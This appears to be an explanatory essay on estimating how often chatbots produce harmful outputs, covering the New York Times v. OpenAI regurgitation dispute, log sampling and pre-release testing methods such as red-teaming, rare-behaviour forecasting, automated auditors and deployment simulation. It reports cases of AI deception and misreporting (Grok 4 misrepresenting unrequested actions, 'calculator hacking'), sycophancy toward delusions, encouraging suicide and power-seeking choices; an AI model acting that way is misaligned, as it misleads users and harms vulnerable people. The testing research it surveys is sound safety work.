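The best-documented test of a claim that a chatbot was manipulated comes from a copyright case. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying its articles to train language models. Its Exhibit J contained 100 examples in which a version of GPT-4 had allegedly produced several paragraphs of Times articles. Both sides call this reproduction of training text "regurgitation".

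OpenAI (2024) replied in a February brief that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and that it took "tens of thousands of attempts" to get the results. It said this person exploited a bug, using deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use, and had to feed in parts of the articles they were trying to extract. OpenAI added, "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way."

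In its *Plaintiff’s Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants’ Partial Motion* (2024), The New York Times called OpenAI's hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false". It said it had given GPT-4 the first few words or sentences of its articles, which it needed to do because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data. The Times doesn't say in that passage how many attempts it made. It also disputed OpenAI's claim that people don't use ChatGPT as a substitute for a Times subscription, saying the press had widely reported that people used it to get round paywalls. It cited a July 2023 Gizmodo story about OpenAI pausing ChatGPT's browsing feature for that reason.

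"Hack" is a strong word for typing the start of an article and letting the model continue. Such a prompt is still far from ordinary use, though, and OpenAI's point about effort is a serious one. If the Times made 50,000 attempts, its 100 examples amount to a success rate of at least one in 500. That is low for someone trying to read the newspaper for free, but far too high for the copying to have been a coincidence, so the model must have stored some of the text.

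In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let most of the case proceed, citing the more than 100 pages of example outputs in Exhibit J, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). But the examples couldn't show how often ordinary people got copied articles, so the publishers needed the logs to find out.

### The fight over 20 million conversations

By then other publishers had sued too, and the court was handling their cases together. According to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis, the publishers wanted the logs to find out whether ChatGPT reproduced their work for real users and to rebut the accusation that they had "hacked" it to manufacture evidence.

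OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, with identifying details removed. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

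Both judges reasoned that conversations without any copying were also relevant because they might help OpenAI's defence. Such conversations also matter statistically. If a company hands over only the conversations that match its own search, nobody else can calculate a rate or check whether the search missed anything.

OpenAI had argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant and that the publishers had conceded this. The publishers denied conceding it (News Plaintiffs, 2025). They cited OpenAI's own research, which suggested that 14 to 24% of users look for information about people, current events, products and recipes, the kind of material they publish. The disagreement affects which conversations should be counted when calculating the rate. As with Meta's figure for sexual content, including low-risk requests makes the problem look rarer than it is among the rest.

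### What the experts found

OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September, reports that the company's expert searched the sample for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim reproductions, or 1.2 per million conversations. The brief also gives rates from the publishers' experts.

| Whose expert | Reported rate | Per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
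| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 1.2 |
| New York Times and Daily News group | 0.00011% | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 0.08 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.02 |

These rates aren't directly comparable. The Intercept's rate of 0.02 per million would mean less than half a case in 20 million conversations, so its expert must have searched a larger set. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the two sides' experts together identified 68 alleged copies in 108 million conversations, and The Intercept's rate would mean about two cases in a set that size. A small publisher also has fewer articles to copy. And since OpenAI chose which of its opponents' results to quote, those opponents may have other results that better support their case.

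The estimated rate is also uncertain because it rests on only 24 cases. If copies turn up independently and rarely, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. The 95% interval for the expected number in a sample this size is then about 15.4 to 35.7, or 0.8 to 1.8 per million.

OpenAI's expert also ran two experiments. In the first, prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles produced no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs, although a test of that size could easily miss regurgitation that occurs once in a million outputs. The second used more than 9,400 adversarial prompts on 19 articles and extracted 2.3% of their content on average. According to OpenAI, experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, along with models and settings unavailable in ChatGPT, and extracted parts of fewer than 2.6%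 of the articles. They got less than 4.4% of the text of those articles on average.

OpenAI presents these percentages as proof that regurgitation is hard to produce, and for any one article they are. But a weakness that rarely shows up in ordinary use can still be widespread in a model. The Times alone is suing over about six million articles, so if the true share is close to 2.6%, the models had memorised parts of well over 100,000 of them.

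On present evidence, OpenAI was right that normal people rarely get copied articles from ChatGPT. Even if the Times made 50,000 attempts, its success rate was more than 1,600 times the rate in the logs. But the sample can't show whether the Times hacked anything, because it contains only conversations from the consumer version of ChatGPT. The publishers say OpenAI searched its separate API logs for the Exhibit J examples soon after the Times sued, and later destroyed virtually all of those logs. In March 2026 OpenAI was still asking the court for the prompts behind the exhibit and for permission to question the Times's consultant, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

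### From a rate to a daily count

To turn 1.2 per million into a daily number, we need to know how many conversations ChatGPT has each day. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) put ChatGPT's traffic at 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 2.6 billion a day. OpenAI staff and academic economists wrote the study, and OpenAI (2025) cited it in a letter to the court.

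However, OpenAI told the court in a filing that each log in the sample is a complete conversation with several prompts and answers, not a single message (quoted in Brodkin, 2025, *OpenAI slams court order*). The daily count therefore depends on how many messages people send in a typical conversation.

| Assumed user messages per conversation | Conversations a day | Verbatim copies a day |
|---|---|---|
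| 1 | 2.6 billion | About 3,100 |
| 5 | 510 million | About 620 |
| 10 | 260 million | About 310 |

Five is a reasonable guess, and it gives a Poisson interval of roughly 400 to 920 copies a day. The calculation also assumes that July 2025 was typical of the period the sample covers. ChatGPT has grown since then, so the same rate would now produce more copies.

A few hundred copies a day is perhaps 200,000 a year, but the passages are so short that a publisher would find it hard to defend calling this mass copying. The longest verbatim passages that OpenAI's brief mentions were 29 and 43 words, whereas the Exhibit J examples ran to several paragraphs. A copied sentence or two is unlikely to make anyone cancel a newspaper subscription.

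### Why the sample may be unreliable

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. Their motion, News Plaintiffs (2026), argues that OpenAI distorted the sample and should be punished for it. Each of their complaints describes a way any company's logs could be misleading.

OpenAI reportedly deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, including some after a May 2025 court order to preserve them. The missing conversations include temporary chats and chats that users deleted themselves. We can't tell how this affects the measured rate of copying, since users have little reason to hide a paragraph of news. It could matter a lot for other harms, because people may be more likely to delete a conversation about suicide or sex than one about cooking.

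The publishers also say OpenAI replaced 10% of the conversations chosen for the sample, partly because it had deleted them and partly because of processing errors. These replacements alone are very unlikely to have hidden a common problem. Even if the two million lost conversations had contained copies at ten times the rate of the rest, they would have added about 24 cases and roughly doubled the overall rate to 2.3 per million.

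The bigger concern is that, according to the publishers, the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had browsed the web. When ChatGPT browses, it can fetch an article and copy from it, whether or not the model memorised anything in training. People also used browsing to get round paywalls in 2023. A sample with too little browsing would therefore understate copying in the kind of use that worries publishers most.

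Redaction can also hide copies, because news stories are full of names and a search for identical text can miss a copied sentence if a name in it is blacked out. OpenAI first produced the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, which an AI tool had applied to protect users' privacy. Judge Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, but the publishers say it still blacked out many of their names and web addresses.

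OpenAI had also built a filter to block regurgitation, so logs recorded while it was running measure how often the finished product copies, rather than how often the model would copy without it. That rate is right for judging what users experience today, but it can't show what they experienced before the filter existed. In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

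Those older logs give OpenAI some support. Across them and the 20 million, 108 million conversations in all, the experts identified 68 alleged copies. Even if all 68 had come from the older logs, the rate there would be 0.8 per million, no higher than in the newer sample. So the filter probably isn't hiding a much higher rate of alleged copying. This is only a rough check, because the older logs contain no browsing conversations and the experts may have searched the two sets differently.

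The count of copied passages depends on what qualifies as a match. A threshold of five identical words in a row would count stock phrases such as "the White House said on Monday" as copies, while a threshold of 50 would exclude every verbatim passage found so far. A strict search for identical text also misses a paragraph with a few words changed. The publishers complain about close summaries too, although Judge Stein has ruled that merely sharing an article's facts isn't infringement.

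One of the publishers' accusations is relevant to every company that says it can't produce such figures. In May 2025 OpenAI told the court that it could not search a large set of logs for specific content and that building a tool to do so would be costly. The publishers say an OpenAI witness admitted in April 2026 that the company already had such tools, and that by June 2023 it had assembled 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. Much of the testimony is blacked out in the public version. OpenAI rejects the accusations, saying the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and to avoid having to prove their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It described the disputed conduct as routine in a hard-fought case (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

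### Where the case stands

On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. In their motion, the publishers make claims about copied outputs only against Microsoft for now, because the same claims against OpenAI must wait for a decision on the sample. OpenAI repeated its figure of 24 in 20 million in another brief on 23 October. The court had not ruled when PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reported on the brief the next day.

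The court may never decide whether the Times hacked ChatGPT. How people use ChatGPT mattered most to the claim that OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to their users' infringement. The publishers dropped their main version of that claim after the Supreme Court ruled in Cox Communications v. Sony. In August 2026, Judge Stein refused to let the Times and the Daily News group add a new version against Microsoft (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026). The main issue left is whether training on the articles was fair use, which doesn't depend on the prompts in Exhibit J or who wrote them.

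### Users at risk and bad answers

For other kinds of harm, the public depends on what companies choose to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even these small percentages come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

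Those numbers measure how many users may be at risk. The count would still be 1.2 million if ChatGPT responded perfectly every time, so critics who present it as the number of people harmed by ChatGPT are wrong, and 0.15% is not the rate at which ChatGPT gives harmful answers.

We also need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly to these people, and OpenAI has published only part of this. OpenAI scored its new version of GPT-5 as behaving as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. These conversations were chosen to be hard, so we can't apply the remaining 9% to the 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that the update had cut inadequate responses in real conversations on these topics by 65%, but it didn't say how many remained. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of the 1.2 million, that would be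 12,000 people a week.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, more directly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI models to classify about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for potential disempowerment, meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, lead them to adopt values that weren't their own, or lead them to act in ways they might regret. About one in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude enthusiastically confirmed a theory that people were persecuting the user. The rate was about one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Separately, about one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

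An AI classifier flagged roughly 1,150 of 1.5 million conversations for potential severe distortion of reality. That is one in 1,300, or about 770 per million, more than 600 times the rate of verbatim copying in the ChatGPT logs. The comparison is crude, because identical text is easy to recognise, while the classifier has to judge whether a conversation might distort somebody's beliefs. If it wrongly flagged just one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of the 1,150 flags would be false alarms. Most of these users may also have come to no harm, because the classifier flagged potential distortion.

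The study still poses a problem for the view that manipulation explains harmful outputs, because the users weren't trying to make Claude fail. They often asked for the reassurance or instructions that put them at risk, and Claude went along. They also tended to rate these conversations higher than others, so a company that relies on thumbs-up ratings might mistake the problem for a success.

### When rarity supports the company

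A low rate of harmful answers shows that most conversations go well, but not who was responsible for the rest. For example, people might try to break the chatbot in 1,000 out of a million conversations and get a harmful answer in 10% of them, or 100. If the other 999,000 conversations produce a harmful answer once in every 10,000, that adds about 100 more. The overall rate is then about 0.02%, the same rate Meta gave for sexual content, and about half of the people who got harmful answers did nothing to provoke them.

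The company can tell adversarial prompting from ordinary use by reading the conversations. In the New York Times case there are only 24, so one person could read them in an afternoon. If most of those users had pasted in the start of an article and asked for the rest, that would support OpenAI's claim about normal people more strongly than the rate alone does. The claim would be weaker if most had asked a plain question about the news, even if such conversations were rare.

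Averages can also hide a serious failure. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's Hitler posts were live for 16 hours. Even if they had spoiled every answer Grok gave in that time, those answers would have made up less than 0.2% of a year's total, assuming steady traffic. A company that blames users for an incident should therefore give the rate for the hours and the kind of request in dispute. For instance, xAI could not reasonably have called Grok's sexualised pictures rare in early January 2026, when they made up roughly half of the images Grok posted.

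A low rate of harmful outputs best supports a company's defence when the sample is sound, the harm is mild, and the few bad conversations show users working to get those outputs. OpenAI's evidence about copied news articles comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, though the sample is disputed and the prompts have not been read. The same rate would be a poor defence if the chatbot had encouraged people to kill themselves. Even at one in a million, it would have encouraged hundreds of people a day to do so, few of whom would have been trying to manipulate it.

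## What a test before release can and cannot find

Logs show how often a chatbot has failed, but only after people have received the bad answers. Before release, a company has to choose prompts, run them and judge the replies, and what it learns depends mostly on how it chose the prompts.

Let H(x) be the harm we should expect from a prompt x, averaged over the different answers the chatbot might give, and let D(x) be the share of ordinary prompts that are x. A tester can then try to estimate two quantities:

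Worst case = the maximum of H(x) over all possible prompts x

Average case = the sum of D(x) × H(x) over all possible prompts x

Red teams look for a chatbot's worst behavior, while tests that resemble real traffic estimate its average behavior. A chatbot can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, one chatbot might give working instructions for a nerve agent in reply to one bizarre 300-word prompt but otherwise behave perfectly. Another might give bad diet advice in answer to one food question in 50 but never do anything worse. A red team searching for weapons recipes might reject the first chatbot and approve the second, while a test made of ordinary questions would probably lead to the opposite decisions.

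If a model's risk of harmful output were low even on the worst possible prompt, its average risk would also be low. A red team can't establish this, because even if it finds no harmful output, a prompt it didn't try might produce some. With leading models, skilled red teams usually do find harmful outputs. According to the UK government, every system its AI Security Institute tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. But the time its testers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, so the effort a jailbreak takes is more informative than whether testers find one.

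### How many prompts it takes

If a failure occurs in a share p of responses, the chance of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen prompts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Failure rate | Chance that 200 prompts find it | Chance that 10,000 prompts find it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance | Cases a day in 100 million messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 98% | Almost 100% | About 150 | 2 million |
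| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | Over 99.9% | About 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 10% | About 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.002% | 0.1% | About 30 million | 10 |

If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of prompts, testers need to run about 3/p prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A company could therefore run 10,000 prompts and find nothing wrong, and the chatbot could still give 1,000 people a harmful answer on the first day if enough people use it.

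However, p depends on which prompts the tester draws from. Suppose a chatbot favours its owner in half of all questions that compare the owner with someone else, but such questions are so rare that the fault affects only 1 in 100,000 messages. A tester who samples from all traffic needs about 300,000 prompts to find the fault, while one who thinks to ask for such comparisons has a 97% chance of finding it within five prompts. A company can therefore use this arithmetic to excuse missing a rare failure only if nobody could reasonably have guessed where to look.

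Comparing the failure rates of two versions takes more prompts than finding a failure once. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an update had raised a failure rate from 1 to 2 in 100,000, a company would need more than two million prompts on each version.

Somebody also has to judge the answers, and automated graders make mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a run of 300,000 prompts will produce about 3,000 false alarms. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the grader will catch at most about three real failures in the same run. A second grader with the same error rate would cut the false alarms to about 30, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Two graders that both flag the word "bomb", for example, would flag the same harmless refusals. People could also read all 3,000 flagged answers in 50 hours, at a minute each, which is reasonable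 for a large company when the harm is serious.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A single answer shows only whether a prompt produced harm on that occasion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will probably look safe in one trial, but the one harmful answer suggests that a slightly different prompt might work more often.

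The method has four steps:

1. Take a set of test prompts and estimate the elicitation probability p of each, either by running it many times or, for one specific answer, by reading the probability directly from the model.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line that relates those scores to the logarithm of how rare they are. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, gives reasons to expect a line of this kind.
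4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

Here is a simplified example with two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 prompts, suppose the riskiest 1% have an elicitation probability, p, of at least 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest prompt has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Between those points, −ln p falls by 25%, from 9.2 to 6.9. The method assumes that it falls by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in prompts, to 5.2 for 10,000 prompts and 3.9 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore have about a 2% chance of producing the harmful answer, roughly 20 times the highest chance in the test.

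Many small risks can also add up. The chance of at least one harmful answer, when each of n prompts runs once, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of 10,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 63%, even though retrying any one of them would almost always produce a harmless answer.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models, using automatically written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is precise enough to tell a likely problem from a remote one, but not to calculate how many people will be harmed. Across a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the riskiest prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72%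 for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make an unsafe model look ready for release.

In another test, they varied the system prompt instead of the user's request, generating 100,000 versions that gave the model different jobs and personalities. They forecast whether any version would lead the model to choose options such as seeking power. These forecasts were again fairly accurate, though the questions were multiple-choice. A company could use the same approach to look for harmful interactions between its own instructions and ordinary questions.

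The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. Attackers adapt, and product changes can attract new kinds of requests, so a forecast that is accurate for one set of prompts can be badly wrong for another. The experiments also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, much less than the gap between a typical test and a large chatbot's traffic.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, RareTrap, which estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. It starts with random prompts and keeps those that produce the most extreme answers. It then generates variations on those prompts, keeps the ones whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeats. If each round keeps the top 10%, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. RareTrap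 could estimate such probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations, and it worked on ten open-weight models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Unlike ordinary red-teaming, RareTrap tracks probability as it searches. But Eshra and colleagues tested it only on answers that were far too long or repetitive, using prompts drawn from random points in another model's vocabulary. They warn that the results don't estimate how often real users would see a behaviour. A company would need a more realistic source of prompts before it could use the method to predict harm to customers.

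### Searching for prompts that people might type

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, searches for unexpected behaviour that a single prompt can trigger. Its catalogue, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), used two kinds of search on six open-weight models. One used information from inside a model to gradually alter prompts and bring the model closer to a chosen behaviour. The other generated and tested prompts in bulk. An automated judge checked each answer against a list of yes-or-no questions, and the researchers reran successful prompts to estimate how often they triggered the behaviour.

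The catalogue contains more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour and 175,000 transcripts. One user said they were exhausted and "so dirty" after scrubbing the kitchen floor and asked for a good grout cleaner. The model, Inkling, recommended baking soda and hydrogen peroxide, then made a sexual advance. In a far more serious case, a user's medical bills were ruining the family. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told the user to end their own life, then contradicted itself by adding crisis-line advice.

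Neither prompt asked for the harmful content, so these failures are hard to blame on the user. But a search may be more likely to find prompts with unusual features, such as the accidental double meaning in the grout question. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses to the prompt and others nearly every time, but these rates don't measure how many people would type a similar prompt.

The search also exposed faults in the grading. An early judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement to self-harm, and a search that rewards whatever the judge flags will find more and more of these mistakes. Chowdhury and colleagues had people review the transcripts and revised the rules until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the reviewers'.

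Very rare behaviours are also hard to find this way, because when nearly every attempt scores zero, the software can't tell which prompts are getting closer. Transluce's propensity bound, or PRBO, gives it a smoother score. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann explained that the method samples from a separate "proposal model". Roughly, that model generates answers that would show the behaviour, and the software uses the tested model's chance of giving those answers to calculate a minimum probability for the behaviour. In 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce describes how it trained agents with this score to write realistic prompts. Because the score is only a minimum, it can show that a failure is common enough to worry about but not that it is rare.

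*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) describes a way to search for categories of prompts that lead a chatbot to behave badly, instead of individual prompts. A category might be questions in Chinese about family roles. One model invents categories, and another writes many realistic questions for each. The chatbot answers them, and a third model scores how badly the answers break a rule such as "The assistant should not be sexist." A filter lowers the scores of questions that openly ask for bad behaviour. The search then concentrates on the worst categories, either by training the model that invents them or by asking a language model what the highest-scoring questions so far have in common.

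Rahn and colleagues tested seven models against 12 rules. Their searches consistently found worse categories of questions than random sampling did with the same number of questions. In one case, questions about future technology were much more likely to produce claims that AI would rule humanity if they were in Chinese and asked for a chronological list. A real student might well type such a question, though few testers would think to try that combination.

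This approach also addresses part of the complaint that red-teaming is contrived. If many different questions in an ordinary category fail, the company can't blame the failures on one peculiar phrase. To predict the number of bad answers, it would still need to measure how much of its traffic falls into that category.

### Automated auditors

Some faults appear only after several messages or when the chatbot uses a tool. Anthropic released Petri, a testing tool, in October 2025 because human testers could not cover all these possibilities. A researcher describes a situation, and an auditor model plays the user and simulates the chatbot's tools over many turns. The auditor can go back and try a different approach if the first one fails. Other models then score the transcripts.

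For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 scenarios on every model tested, producing 362 transcripts per model. Three judge models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored every transcript. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and misrepresented them when the auditor asked.

Petri's scores don't measure how often users will encounter such behaviour. Anthropic says the absolute values depend on how many scenarios could plausibly produce it, and that the mix of scenarios is largely arbitrary. The scores are more useful for comparing models on the same scenarios or finding a transcript that engineers should investigate.

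Bloom, another tool from Anthropic's researchers, measures one chosen behaviour in more depth. It analyses the behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, plays them out with a simulated user and judges the results (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). A conversation counts as showing the behaviour if it scores at least 7 out of 10.

Gupta and colleagues applied Bloom to 16 models and four behaviours, including sycophancy towards users with delusions. Each model had 100 conversations per behaviour, and the researchers repeated the process three times. In a separate check, they secretly instructed models to behave in ten unusual ways and compared them with unmodified versions. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, the unmodified model promoted itself just as much.

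The best judge's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, which is good, but the judge could still be wrong about individual conversations. Results also depended on which model played the user. For one behaviour, an exaggerated cheerfulness that grew during the conversation, the altered and normal models differed by about six points when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user and by about one when GPT-5 did. A company could therefore get a reassuring result because its simulated user was bad at drawing out the fault.

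Anthropic now routinely uses these tools in testing. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that the company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated audit with 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. Even if an audit this large never showed a given failure, that failure could still occur in about one in 770 similar sessions.

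### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. It gave an example in which ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages over a long period, give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. This is strong evidence that the problem exists, because OpenAI had access to the conversations and little reason to exaggerate its own fault. OpenAI didn't report how often it happens.

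A long conversation is riskier than a short one even if the safeguards don't weaken. If each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 2% after 20 turns and 18% after 200. To show that the safeguards are weakening, a tester has to compare the share of replies that are harmful early and late in otherwise similar conversations.

Harmful replies may become more frequent as a conversation goes on because the chatbot's earlier answers become part of its context. One reply that accepts a user's delusion makes the next such reply more likely, and it may also make the user more distressed or more certain of the delusion. Tests of single prompts miss both effects.

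Simulated conversations like those of Kirgis and colleagues are an obvious remedy, but their study was small. A sample of 56 conversations has about a 32% chance of missing a problem that affects one in 50, and a 20-turn conversation is short compared with months of daily use.

Adding turns doesn't solve the problem of sample size. A company that simulates 1,000 conversations of 200 turns gets 200,000 replies, but replies within a conversation influence one another, so it has only 1,000 independent trials for a fault that builds up slowly. The company also has to make the simulated user believable, because a model playing a distressed person may repeat itself or accept reassurance sooner than a real person would.

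Researchers are also trying to predict when a conversation will go wrong. *Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad* (Townsend, 2026) describes a mathematical model for this, which researchers at George Washington University developed for AI models that run locally. A company with a commercial chatbot can avoid some of the guesswork by starting its tests from long conversations that real users have already had.

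### Replaying past traffic on the new version

OpenAI uses a method called deployment simulation, which is in effect a replay test on a huge scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
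3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then use fixed graders to measure the rates of known kinds.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and see whether the predictions were right.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and 20 categories of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about the use of tools. Among categories whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall 84% of the time. On the subset where OpenAI could make a direct comparison, the simulation was right 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, which had caused trouble for earlier models, was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

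OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in its predicted rates. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7. The method was less useful when rates had changed little. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, although it beat that assumption in eight of the 11 categories that changed substantially.

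The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product. Engineers may be able to fix these differences, but until they do, a low predicted rate for a dangerous behaviour isn't enough to justify a release.

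Tools are especially hard to simulate because the new model may try to read a page or change a file that no longer exists. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to prevent. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools, with access to old tool results and a copy of the code from that time. In a test using GPT-5.5, a judge tried to pick the real continuation from a pair and chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the imitating model didn't have the old results and code, the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

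The sample also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If people in distress are more likely to use temporary chats, the predictions will be least reliable for them. A new feature, such as editing strangers' photos on X, may have hardly any past traffic to replay.

Replaying the next reply tests long conversations only in part, because the old model wrote the chatbot's earlier messages. A new model that flatters people slightly more might have produced a very different conversation by the fiftieth turn. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments with several simulated turns, but those experiments measured overall predictions, so they don't rule out an effect on the few people who have very long conversations.

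OpenAI says the simulation method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's July 2025 traffic of about 2.6 billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen about 13,000 times a day. A failure that occurred once in 10 million messages would probably not appear in a simulation with a million conversations, yet it would happen about 260 times a day. OpenAI therefore still considers red-teaming and targeted tests of rare, severe harms necessary.

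Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of cases, the test correctly predicted which of two models would do better. This makes it useful for spotting large problems, and a small company without years of logs can start with it.

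### Releasing in stages

A staged rollout, like an A/B test, starts with a small share of users. If a service handles 100 million messages a day, a 1% rollout tests the release on a million real messages a day. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 messages would happen about ten times on the first day, and there would be a 95% chance of at least one case in just over seven hours.

The company still has to notice harmful replies during the rollout, and users' ratings won't be enough. It needs graders to scan the replies, people to read what the graders flag, and a rule, written in advance, for stopping the rollout. Otherwise the early users experience the harm without protecting anyone else.

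The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before deployment remains necessary but can no longer be the main means of control. It recommends staged deployment, live monitoring, procedures for handling incidents and repeated decisions about whether to keep a model in use. This is good advice for failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to find and mild enough to tolerate a few times. It is much less suitable for a chatbot that might encourage suicide, because a single case during the first stage of deployment could be fatal.

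A short rollout will also miss harms that take months to develop. It may not attract hostile users either, since a coordinated group like the one that targeted Tay has little reason to organise before the product is widely available. Red-teamers therefore have to attempt such attacks themselves.

### Unfamiliar failures and missing context

Most tests measure what someone has already decided to look for. A grader for hate speech won't detect that a chatbot keeps mentioning goblins. Open-ended audits can help, and OpenAI found that its simulation would have exposed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. But the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit, so this success doesn't show how many unfamiliar failures the audit would miss.

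Sometimes nobody tests for a failure that is already well known. sjadler (2025), who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI hadn't run the right tests for sycophancy before ChatGPT began flattering users. That was a failure of planning, and more computing power wouldn't have fixed it.

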